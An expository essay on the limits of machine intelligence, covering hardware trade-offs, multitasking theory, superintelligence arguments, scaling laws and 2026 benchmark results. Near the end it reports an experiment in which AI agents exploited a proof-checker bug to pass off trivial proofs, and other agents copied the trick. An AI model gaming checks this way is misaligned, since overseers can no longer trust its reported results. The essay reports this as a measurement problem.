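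Work outside the computer adds sequential steps that no chip can shorten. Takahashi (2018), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, observes that every physical process takes time, and that an AI system looking for better hardware would have to test its ideas by experiment. If such experiments take up 5% of a project's time, and nobody can speed them up or run them in parallel, even infinitely fast thinking would make the project only 20 times faster. Amdahl's law is therefore more relevant to how fast intelligent machines could change the world, or improve themselves, than to how intelligent they could become.

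Takahashi also discusses systems whose parts are spread across many places. Signals take time to travel between the parts, so the faster a system has to react, the less computing it can use.

One way round this is to place copies of the system wherever it may have to react, but the copies then have to agree. Takahashi cites a theorem that when the link between copies fails, no design can let them all keep acting and also guarantee that they agree. If a copy in London loses its link to one in Tokyo, both can keep acting and risk contradicting each other, or they can stop until the link returns. Takahashi accepts that in many cases a system can avoid such problems by waiting long enough. Human organisations have the same problem, and they communicate much more slowly.

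### What batching does to delay

A chip that serves many users at once faces a different trade-off between parallelism and delay. Olin-Ammentorp's formula for the energy per token is

E(b) = (mb + k) ÷ b,

where k is the energy to read the weights once, b is the number of requests that share it, and m is the energy each request needs for itself.

For a model that uses 32 billion 8-bit weights for each token, k is about 1.5 joules, and m is about 0.064 joules on a chip that does 10¹² FLOP per joule. Reading the weights at 3.3 terabytes a second takes about 10 milliseconds, and the arithmetic takes 0.064 milliseconds per request at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. If the chip can read and calculate at the same time, the shortest possible delay is the longer of the reading time and the total arithmetic time.

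| Requests in the batch | Energy per token | Shortest delay between tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.56 joules | 10 milliseconds |
| 10 | 0.21 joules | 10 milliseconds |
| 100 | 0.08 joules | 10 milliseconds |
| 1,000 | 0.07 joules | 64 milliseconds |

In this simple calculation, going from one request at a time to 100 adds no delay and cuts the energy per token to a twentieth. Going from 100 to 1,000 cuts the remaining energy per token by less than a fifth and makes every user wait six times as long.

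Real chips begin to slow down earlier. Olin-Ammentorp plots measurements of 12 language models on recent Nvidia chips, and the typical time between tokens rises as batches get larger. The chip also has to store and move separate intermediate results for each request. Requests arrive at random times, so an operator who wants large batches may have to keep some users waiting. The best batch size differs from model to model.

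The brain is efficient and has short delays without batching, so the trade-off between efficiency and delay is a result of how current machines are engineered. They keep memory separate from arithmetic, and a machine built differently could avoid the trade-off. It also doesn't limit what a model can do. An operator who needs the fastest possible answers can give one user a whole chip and use about 20 times as much energy per token.

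### Flexibility against efficiency

Michael Conrad, who studied computing in living things, argued in *The Price of Programmability* (1988) that no system can be highly programmable, highly efficient and highly evolvable at once.

Programmers must know what a machine will do with their instructions. Each part of the machine therefore has to behave as the manual describes, whatever the other parts are doing, so engineers prevent most of the ways the parts could affect one another. Conrad thought this wasted much of what matter can do.

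An enzyme is at the other extreme. It recognises its target by shape, with many atoms interacting at once, and does this quickly and with very little energy, but nobody can reprogram it.

Evolvability means that small random changes often produce small, useful changes in behaviour. Enzymes are evolvable because replacing one amino acid often alters their action only slightly, whereas deleting one character usually breaks a computer program. Conrad thought that evolvable systems need spare parts to soften the effect of each change, which also makes the systems somewhat less efficient.

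Nobody has proved Conrad's principle for all machines, and the result depends on how one defines the three properties, but modern AI fits it fairly well. A neural network learns through many small changes to its weights, much as Conrad thought an evolvable system should, and it runs on programmable chips. Being both evolvable and programmable requires billions of separate arithmetic steps, where a physical network could add by combining currents. Sandberg thought that building chips for one kind of computation could cut energy use by a factor of 10 to 100, which gives a rough idea of how much extra energy programmability requires. That is a lot of electricity, though a company can afford it.

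In 2022 the neural network researcher Geoffrey Hinton proposed giving up some of this flexibility. Ordinary chips of the same model all carry out instructions in exactly the same way, so weights that work on one chip work on all of them. Hinton calls this kind of computation immortal because if a chip burns out, the same weights can be loaded onto another.

Making every chip behave identically takes precise manufacturing and enough energy to keep each bit reliable. Hinton suggested using cheap analog parts whose exact behaviour nobody knows. The voltage on a wire can represent a signal, and how easily current flows through a part can represent a weight. The current is then the product of the two, and currents that meet on a wire add together. Each device would learn weights that suited its own quirks, and those weights would be useless in any other device. Hinton called this "mortal computation"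 because it "dies with the hardware", as quoted in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024).

People have since used the term in slightly different ways. *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* defines it as any computation that isn't a combination of standard operations that a whole class of hardware can carry out. *Mortal Computation* (2023) uses a stricter definition, in which designers must develop the software and hardware together and the software has no meaning without its own hardware.

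A mortal machine also needs a new way to learn. The usual training method works backwards through the network to find how each weight contributed to an error, which requires an accurate description of every part. Hinton's alternative uses only forward passes, two at each step. *The Predictive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2023) develops this into a method with three forward passes and calls it a promising candidate for analog chips. Neither method has trained a leading language model.

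The larger drawback is that what one device learns can't be copied directly to another. Hinton suggested that a new device could learn by imitating an old one's answers, but this takes much longer than copying a file. Training GPT-6 Astra used about as much energy as 120,000 to 160,000 human brains use in 30 years. Even if each mortal machine could learn with as little energy as a person, training a million of them would take more energy than training Astra once and copying it. Mortal computation makes more sense where running the model takes most of the energy, or where every device has to learn something different anyway.

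### Specialised and neuromorphic chips

Chips already on sale give some evidence about how much a chip gives up by being flexible. Neuromorphic chips, which borrow features of the brain, keep memory close to the processing and calculate only when something changes. Riaz describes cameras that apply the same idea, in which each pixel sends a signal only when the light reaching it changes. These cameras use a fraction of an ordinary camera's power, follow fast motion without blur and work in both bright sunlight and near darkness. Engineers have used them to track debris in space. The Australian company BrainChip sells a neuromorphic processor for cameras and sensors that must run on very little power.

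IBM reported in 2023 that its NorthPole chip, which keeps all its memory beside its arithmetic units, classified about 25 times as many images per joule as a graphics chip made with a comparable process. However, NorthPole can run networks but not train them, and it has no outside memory, so a large model has to be divided among many chips. This is what one would expect if flexibility reduces efficiency, and the gain is within Sandberg's range.

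Other specialised chips have done less well. UPMEM's memory chips, for example, saved energy on some database operations but used more on others. Riaz expects neuromorphic designs to become a range of specialised chips that work alongside graphics processors without replacing them.

But a chip's flexibility is different from a mind's. The units that do most of an AI chip's computation are very inflexible, since they only multiply and add tables of numbers. The same units can be used to translate a poem, write software or plan a journey, because the network's weights determine what it does. Even a chip that could run only one fixed kind of network might support a very flexible thinker. Conrad's principle and Hinton's proposal are both about hardware, so they bear on the resources it may take to run and copy a given level of intelligence, but imply very little about how high that level can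 be.

### Fast learning against doing several tasks at once

People have trouble doing two demanding tasks at once. In *Rationalizing constraints on the capacity for cognitive control*, Musslick and Cohen argue that this limit comes from tasks sharing representations, the patterns of activity that stand for things. Psychologists once explained the limit by assuming that the brain has a central processor that can handle only one thing at a time, but that is hard to reconcile with billions of neurons working in parallel.

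Ravi, Musslick and colleagues (2020), in *Navigating the Trade-Off between Multi-Task Learning and Learning to Multitask*, show the problem with a simulated drone flying over an ocean that contains whales, dolphins, orcas and boats. The drone has two inputs, a GPS position and a camera image, and gives two outputs, a location in the image and a type of object. This makes four tasks:

| Input | Output: location | Output: type of object |
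|---|---|---|
| GPS position | Find where that position lies in the image | Say what is likely to be there |
| Camera image | Find where the object is | Say what the object is |

The network could use one group of units to represent the image for both image tasks. What it learns about images while finding objects would then help it name them, so it would learn faster. But the tasks can interfere if the drone has to locate a GPS position and name the object in the image at the same time. To name the object, the network has to activate its representation of the image, which is also linked to the location output because the network uses that link to find objects. The network therefore starts to output the object's location as well as the GPS position, and the two locations interfere.

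It could avoid this by representing the image separately for each task. With two inputs and two outputs, this takes four groups of units, compared with two when tasks share representations. With ten of each, it takes 100 groups instead of ten, and each group has to learn from scratch.

Ravi and colleagues varied the proportion of units that the tasks shared, from none to all. With more sharing, the network learned faster but made more mistakes when it did two tasks together. Some interference remained even with no deliberate sharing. In a second experiment, they varied how often the network practised two tasks together during training, from never to 90% of the time. With more of this practice, the network separated its representations and did better at two tasks at once, but it learned more slowly.

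Whether tasks should share representations depends on how much a delay reduces the reward. Sagiv, Musslick and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiency of learning vs. processing*, calculate when a rational learner should be indifferent between shared and separate representations. Suppose the learner faces one task half the time and two tasks the other half, and earns one point for each success. If it shares representations, it has to do the second task later and loses C points for the delay, so it can earn 1.5 − 0.5C points on average. Suppose separate representations avoid the delay but learn so slowly that they produce only 80% as many successes over the whole period. The average is then 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 points. The two choices are equal when C is 0.6, and sharing is better when C is lower.

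In the simulations, the learner often chose to share representations between tasks even when separate ones would have let it do more in the long run, because sharing brought benefits sooner. People may do something similar. A new driver can hardly hold a conversation while driving but becomes able to with experience, which fits the idea that long practice builds separate pathways for tasks people often combine.

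### How strong the multitasking limit is

*A Graph-Theoretic Approach to Multitasking* (Alon, Cohen and colleagues, 2016) proved a theorem about networks of this kind. Suppose a network has n inputs and n outputs, and each input and output takes part in d tasks. Two tasks interfere if they share an input or an output, or if a third task links the input of one to the output of the other. There is always a set of n tasks that share no inputs or outputs, but of which the network can do at most 9n ÷ √d at once. If each input takes part in 10,000 tasks, that is 9% of the set. If each takes part in fewer than 81, the formula sets no limit.

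The theorem is about the worst set of tasks, and other sets may be much easier. Alon and colleagues also found networks that can always do half the tasks in any sufficiently small set at once. Some networks with unevenly distributed connections do better than the formula for networks with evenly distributed ones. Alon and colleagues' limit is stricter for networks with more layers.

In *Universal limits to parallel processing capability of network architectures*, Petri, Musslick and colleagues (2017) trained 480 small networks on between 4 and 30 tasks each and used the overlaps between tasks to predict how many each network could do at once. The predictions agreed almost perfectly with how many the networks could do at 90% accuracy. Petri and colleagues then showed mathematically that the maximum number of simultaneous tasks grows in proportion to a network's size, but the average number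 it can do from a random selection grows far more slowly. A bigger brain of the same design therefore wouldn't be much better at multitasking.

These results assume that interference is all or nothing, although in a brain it comes in degrees. Petri and colleagues accept this, but interference in their trained networks also came in degrees, and the networks still matched the predictions. *Meta-stable states in the hierarchical Dyson model drive parallel processing* (2014) describes a related trade-off in a model of memory. The network can recall two memories at once by splitting into nearly separate halves, but the connections between the halves then store nothing, so it can hold fewer memories.

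Evidence from real brains more strongly supports the claim that tasks share neural components than the claim that sharing makes multitasking worse. *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces* reports that activity in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, used common components for different tasks. For example, a task about colour and a task about shape used the same component to choose a response. *Stimulating prefrontal cortex facilitates training transfer by increasing representational overlap* describes a multitasking training experiment with 178 people. In the group that received weak electrical stimulation of the left prefrontal cortex, people whose brain patterns for the trained tasks became more similar to each other also got faster at a visual search. This links sharing with applying training to other tasks, but it doesn't show that sharing made anyone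 worse at multitasking.

The theorem applies to any network that meets its assumptions, including an artificial one. One assumption is that the network does all the tasks in a single pass, but a computer doesn't have to work that way. Ravi and colleagues note that it could run a separate copy of the network for each task, though they think this is inefficient because the memory and computing needed grow with the number of tasks.

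Batching removes much of that inefficiency. The requests in a batch use the same learned weights, but the chip keeps their intermediate results separate, so they don't interfere with each other. The brain can't do this, because its weights are built into its synapses. A machine with separate memory can learn quickly from shared representations and still do many tasks at once, though each additional task requires more computing.

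## How far above the human level intelligence could go

The trade-offs among parallelism, speed and flexibility affect how much a given piece of thinking costs, but they leave open how much better than ours the thinking could be. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* separates three ways in which a machine could greatly exceed people:

- **Speed superintelligence** does what a human mind can do, but much faster.
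- **Collective superintelligence** consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any person or organisation of today.
- **Quality superintelligence** is at least as fast as a person and can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice.

### What hardware alone could supply

Faster hardware is enough to turn a program that thinks as well as a person into a speed superintelligence. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to the book, points out that the outside world would seem very slow to it. At a thousand times human speed, waiting an hour for a laboratory test would be like a person waiting six weeks.

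More hardware can also run more minds at once. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, estimates that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, based on multiplying the yearly gains from better chips (1.5 times), more spending (2.5 times) and better algorithms (3 times). If that continued for a decade, a company that can run one copy of a program today could run ten billion.

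Whether ten billion copies of a program would form a superintelligence depends on how they divide the work. Human organisations gain both from having many people work at once and from having people who know different things. Copies of one program all know the same things and tend to make the same mistakes. Genewein and colleagues call it an open question how much such a group can gain from working together. By their standard, a superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. A large enough group of programs might meet that standard even if none of them was cleverer than a person.

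Hardware alone can't supply better thinking. A chimpanzee given a thousand years would still not prove a theorem. Some people object that the quality of thinking depends only on speed, because a person with pencil and paper can carry out the steps of any program. But at a minute per multiplication, the person would need about 1.9 billion years to work through one second of a program that does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The person also wouldn't have to understand any of it, which suggests that the better thinking belongs to the program.

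Extra computing capacity helps indirectly, since developers have repeatedly got better models by training larger ones on more data. That works only if the learning method can use the extra computing to make the model more capable.

### Whether people are already near the top

Kelly (2017), who writes about technology, asked what evidence we have that human intelligence isn't the limit. He argues that every physical quantity known to science is finite, including temperature, space and speed, so intelligence is probably finite too. He may be right, but we can't infer from this where the limit is. For thousands of years, a galloping horse was the fastest way to travel over land, even though much higher speeds were possible.

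Kelly also thinks "smarter than humans" is meaningless, because intelligence has many dimensions. A squirrel can remember for years where it hid several thousand acorns, and nobody can rank a parrot, an octopus and a horse on one scale. Because engineers can't improve every dimension at once, he expects machines to beat people at many things, but no single machine to beat them at everything.

Kelly is right that there is no single scale of intelligence. But a machine that beat people at everything wouldn't have to be the best possible machine at anything. A specialised program may always beat a general one with the same resources, yet the general one could still beat every human, especially if it ran on the output of a power station. A computer can also store thousands of specialised programs and run whichever one it needs. Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*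 calls Kelly's arguments unconvincing and says machines will almost certainly surpass us eventually.

The neurosurgeon Jeffrey Arle has proposed a thesis of "asymptotic intelligence", in which intelligence can approach a certain level but never pass it. If so, each improvement brings a smaller gain than the last. Design trade-offs would be one reason to expect such a limit.

It is hard to know where intelligence would level off. In the discussion below the forum post *Why the technological singularity by AGI may never happen*, its writer acknowledged this uncertainty. Human IQs range up to about 200, he wrote, and perhaps intelligence can go a thousand times higher, or perhaps it levels off at 210.

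The evidence we have makes a limit just above human intelligence unlikely. People who replied to the post noted, as Bostrom and others had, that evolution shaped our brains under constraints that had little to do with thinking well. Bostrom also argues in his book that we are probably close to the least intelligent species that could have started a technological civilisation, because we started one as soon as we could. This doesn't prove that intelligence could go far above ours, but if we were at the maximum, evolution would have to have reached it at almost the same time as the minimum needed for science.

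### What the no-free-lunch theorems rule out

In *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), the AI researcher François Chollet argued from the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that no problem-solving method beats random guessing on average over all possible problems. He concluded that general intelligence does not exist, and that a human mind specialises in being human just as an octopus's mind specialises in being an octopus.

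In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky replied with an example about coin flips. If every possible sequence of heads and tails is equally likely, then a thousand heads are as likely to be followed by a tail as by another head, and nobody can predict the next flip better than chance. The theorems average over worlds like that, where neither people nor machines could learn anything useful from the past.

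Our world has patterns, and some methods find more of them than others. One simple method is Laplace's rule. After h heads and t tails, it puts the chance of another head at

(h + 1) ÷ (h + t + 2).

Laplace's rule estimates the chance that a coin will next land heads as the number of heads so far plus one, divided by the number of flips plus two. After 150 heads and 75 tails, the estimate is 151 ÷ 227, or about two-thirds. After a thousand heads in a row, it is 99.9%. If the coin is fair, the estimate soon settles near 50%, and the rule predicts only slightly worse overall than if it had started there. But because the rule uses only the totals, it still gives about 50% when heads and tails strictly alternate, a pattern a person sees almost at once. A person is therefore a more general predictor than Laplace's rule.

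A learner could be more general than a person. Solomonoff induction, an ideal method that no computer can run, would eventually learn any pattern that a short program can produce, including many that no person would ever spot. In a world with patterns, then, it makes sense to call one thinker more general than another, and the theorems give no reason to think that humans are the limit.

Chollet also had better arguments. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes his summary that our environment limits us more than our brains do, and that most human intelligence is in our civilisation. A brilliant child who grew up without language or books would achieve very little.

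A machine can also learn from books, though sometimes it doesn't need them. Yudkowsky's example is AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that studied no human games. It played against itself for three days and became far better than any human. But Go is unusually easy to learn this way, because a computer can play a whole game quickly and can always determine who won.

Medicine is much slower, because experiments on living cells can take months or years. Kelly uses "thinkism" for the mistaken belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He argues that even physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. This is a good argument against sudden leaps in knowledge but a weaker one against superintelligence, because a scientist who needs ten experiments to find the answer is still better than one who needs a thousand. Chollet was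 also arguing against an explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, and slow progress can still add up to a large gain.

A newer argument, from Alexander Lerchner, who worked on the DeepMind report, is that the way developers train today's models may leave them unable to get beyond the concepts people have already put into words. Genewein and colleagues think that a modern model trained on the usual amount of text, but with only the science known before Newton, would be very unlikely to arrive at general relativity.

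If Lerchner is right, such models could be faster and better read than us but never have a really new idea. That limit would apply to only one way of training, though. People got from the science before Newton to relativity through observation and experiment, so a machine that learned from its own observations might do the same.

### Problems that stay hard for any thinker

Some problems get harder so quickly as they grow that extra computing power helps little. Suppose finding the best answer for n items takes 2ⁿ steps, and a machine can solve the problem for 60 items in a day. With a million times as much computing power, it could solve it for only about 80. Many practical problems, such as finding the shortest route through a list of cities, seem to get harder in roughly this way in the worst case.

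This limits superintelligence less than it might appear to. The worst case may be rare, and a good answer is often almost as useful as the best one. In 2006, mathematicians used clever methods to find the provably shortest route through 85,900 points, even though there are far too many possible routes to check each one. Chess programs play extremely well, although no computer will ever play provably perfect chess by searching every possible game.

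For other problems, an almost correct answer is useless. If a cipher is well designed, a key with one wrong digit is no better than a random key, and more intelligence won't help unless the cipher has a flaw. Genewein and colleagues explain that theorists know much less about which problems can be approximated well than about which can't be solved exactly and quickly. Often the only way to learn how well a problem can be approximated is to find a method and run it.

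Chaos also limits prediction, because small errors in measuring a chaotic system grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, measuring today's conditions a thousand times more precisely allows an equally good forecast only about ten days further ahead, and measuring them a million times more precisely adds only about 20 days. More intelligence can't make up for missing measurements, so a superintelligence might be hardly better than a good human forecaster at predicting whether it will rain on a given day next year.

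These limits are real for particular tasks, and people may already be close to some of them. But the same mathematics applies to human brains, which can't search 2⁸⁰ possibilities either, and it sets no general limit at the human level. A thinker can also find a plan that works without a prediction it can't make, such as building a house on higher ground without knowing when the next flood will come.

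### A measure with a maximum nobody can reach

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a scale of intelligence that isn't based on people. They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment can be any game, puzzle or situation that responds to the agent's actions and gives it rewards.

In one of their examples, an agent guesses in each round how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins a dollar if it is right. With fair coins, always guessing one head wins half the time. With biased coins another guess might do better, and an intelligent agent would notice this after a while and switch.

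The agent's score is

Υ = Σ 2⁻ᴷ × V,

where Σ means adding up over every environment that a computer program could produce. V is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, scaled so that it is never more than 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, so simple environments count for more.

An invented example shows how strongly this weighting favors simple environments. Suppose there are only two environments, one with a program of 3 bits and one with a program of 10 bits, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/1,024. An agent that gets the full reward in the simple environment and nothing in the other scores 0.125. An agent that gets 99% of the reward in the simple environment and the full reward in the other scores about 0.1247, which is lower than the score of the agent that fails the harder task completely.

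The highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure belongs to AIXI, an imaginary agent that Hutter had already described. AIXI treats every possible program as a theory about its world and initially gives shorter programs more weight. It rules out theories that don't fit what it sees, then chooses the action with the highest expected reward across the theories that remain. Legg and Hutter acknowledge in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* that their measure is a variant of a ranking from the theory of AIXI, so AIXI's top score is unsurprising.

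No computer can run AIXI, because it would have to work out what every possible program eventually does, including whether it ever finishes. Alan Turing proved that no program can determine in every case whether a program will finish. Real programs can only approximate AIXI from below, and with the simplest methods, each small improvement takes vastly more computing than the last.

The scale has a maximum, but nobody knows where people are on it. Like AIXI, the score can't be computed exactly. Legg (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, examined whether an approximate version could serve as a practical test, and warned that building one isn't straightforward. The score also depends on which programming language is used to measure K, because a program that is short in one language can be long in another. As Takahashi and Hayashi note, the measure ignores physical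 resources, so it can't be used to work out what a machine with a given amount of energy could achieve.

AIXI has the highest score, but we can't use that to estimate how far real systems could surpass humans, just as we can't use the speed of light to estimate how much faster a sprinter could get.

### What ten times the computing buys

If we can't find the limit from theory, the next best guide is how much AI systems improve with extra computing. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's error in predicting text fell roughly as computing to the power −0.05. Ten times the computing therefore cuts the error by about 11% (10⁻⁰·⁰⁵ ≈ 0.89).

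| Increase in computing | Error that remains |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 89% |
| 100 times | 79% |
| 1,000 times | 71% |
| A million times | 50% |
| 10²³ times | 7% |

The last row shows the total increase in effective compute that Davidson and colleagues think energy captured on Earth might allow. Nobody knows whether the trend would last that long, but even if it did, 7% of the error would remain. In reality, the error must level off sooner, because no reader could predict every word of a text.

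Even some optimists accept that returns diminish. When Kelly asked Ray Kurzweil for evidence that AI was improving exponentially, Kurzweil replied that steady gains in ability require exponential increases in computing and complexity. Dettmers agrees that the required effort rises and expects this to end scaling.

But an 11% fall in error doesn't mean an 11% gain in ability, because the error is an average over every word in a large body of text. Much of it comes from words that nobody could guess, such as a stranger's surname. A step that decides whether a mathematical proof is valid counts no more than any other passage of the same length. A model could get much better at such steps while its average error hardly changed.

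Small chances of error also add up over a long task. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calculates how many steps a model can complete before its chance of having made no mistake falls to 50%. If every step has the same chance p of being right, that number is ln 0.5 ÷ ln p.

| Accuracy on each step | Steps with a 50% chance of no mistake |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
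| 99.99% | 6,931 |

Raising a system's accuracy on single steps from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point to its test score, but it lengthens the tasks the system can complete from an hour's work to a day's.

This calculation alone doesn't cancel the falling returns. If the error on each step also fell in proportion to computing raised to the power −0.05, ten times the computing would cut it from 1% to 0.89%, and the model could manage 77 steps instead of 69. Models can handle much longer tasks only if their accuracy on each step improves far faster than Kaplan's curve, perhaps through better training. The formula is also too simple for real models. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* reports that their accuracy changes during long tasks and that they may correct their own mistakes.

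In brains, too, resources predict results poorly. A person has less than twice as many cortical neurons as a gorilla but can do far more than twice as much, although language and schooling account for part of the difference.

Research also has diminishing returns. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up Moore's law now takes 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. They argue that AI could offset this: if programs could do the research, and the number we could run grew tenfold a year, we could run 18 times as many in little more than a year. But this covers only the thinking involved in research, not the experiments.

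### How machines compare with people in 2026

AI has improved very quickly at mathematics. When Epoch AI launched the hardest tier of FrontierMath in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best model solved about 5%. Epoch AI later found many errors in the wider collection and published a corrected set in June 2026, with 43 problems in this tier. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on that set in September, or 42 of the 43. It then solved the only problem that no AI had solved before. No mathematician specialises in all the fields the problems cover, so probably no individual could match that score.

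These problems had known answers, but models have also begun to work on open questions. Genewein and colleagues' list of recent results includes a claimed proof about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it hadn't released. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warns that those without Lean proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). Lean can't check whether a theorem is interesting, so mathematicians will need some time to judge how much of this work matters.

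Persuasion is harder to measure, because the result depends on the audience, the subject and the human opponent. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025), 900 people debated online with either another person or the model. When GPT-4 had some personal details about its opponent, it was more persuasive than the human debaters in 64% of the comparisons that had a winner. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger et al., 2025), people earned extra for persuading others to choose particular answers in a quiz. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still did better than they did, whether the answers were right or wrong. The human persuaders in both experiments were ordinary participants rather than professionals, so the results only show an advantage over typical people who are trying hard. Both models are old by the standards of 2026.

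Machines still do worse than people on some tasks that people find manageable. Humans can solve all the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported that the best AI score was about 0.5% when the test launched in March 2026. By September, Astra had reached 62.7% in the standard setup. It still trailed people there, but not when it could keep its earlier reasoning.

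AutomationBench is a better test of ordinary office work, and Astra scored 41.4% on it, failing more often than it succeeded. A company can't leave such a system to run its workflows alone, however good it is at mathematics. Office work is harder to check than mathematics. A computer can check a proof in Lean or the answer to a problem, which gives developers a clear signal to train on, but an office task may go wrong in ways that no automatic check detects.

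### Why a test score can't reveal the limit

A score above the human level shows little more than that people aren't at the top in that subject. Even a broad test stops being informative once a system gets nearly everything right, because slightly better and vastly better systems both score about 100%.

Writing harder tests is difficult because somebody has to know the right answers. Mistakes in a test can also hide what a system can do. OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed in SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming test. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that at least 59.4% of those problems had checks that rejected correct solutions.

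Systems can also exploit mistakes that make their scores too high. In one experiment that Genewein and colleagues describe, a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents objected and tried to alert the organisers, but a score based only on the checker would have counted the false proofs as successes. As systems become more capable, it gets harder for people to distinguish brilliant answers from cheating.

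Contests between machines avoid part of this problem, because the scale doesn't stop at the best human. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one in 2016. AlphaGo Zero then beat that version of AlphaGo by 100 games to none, so it was possible to play far better than the best humans. But that result only covers Go, and nobody has devised a contest of general intelligence. Open scientific problems come closest, since they cover many subjects and have no maximum score, but they are solved so rarely and irregularly that they make a very slow and noisy measure.
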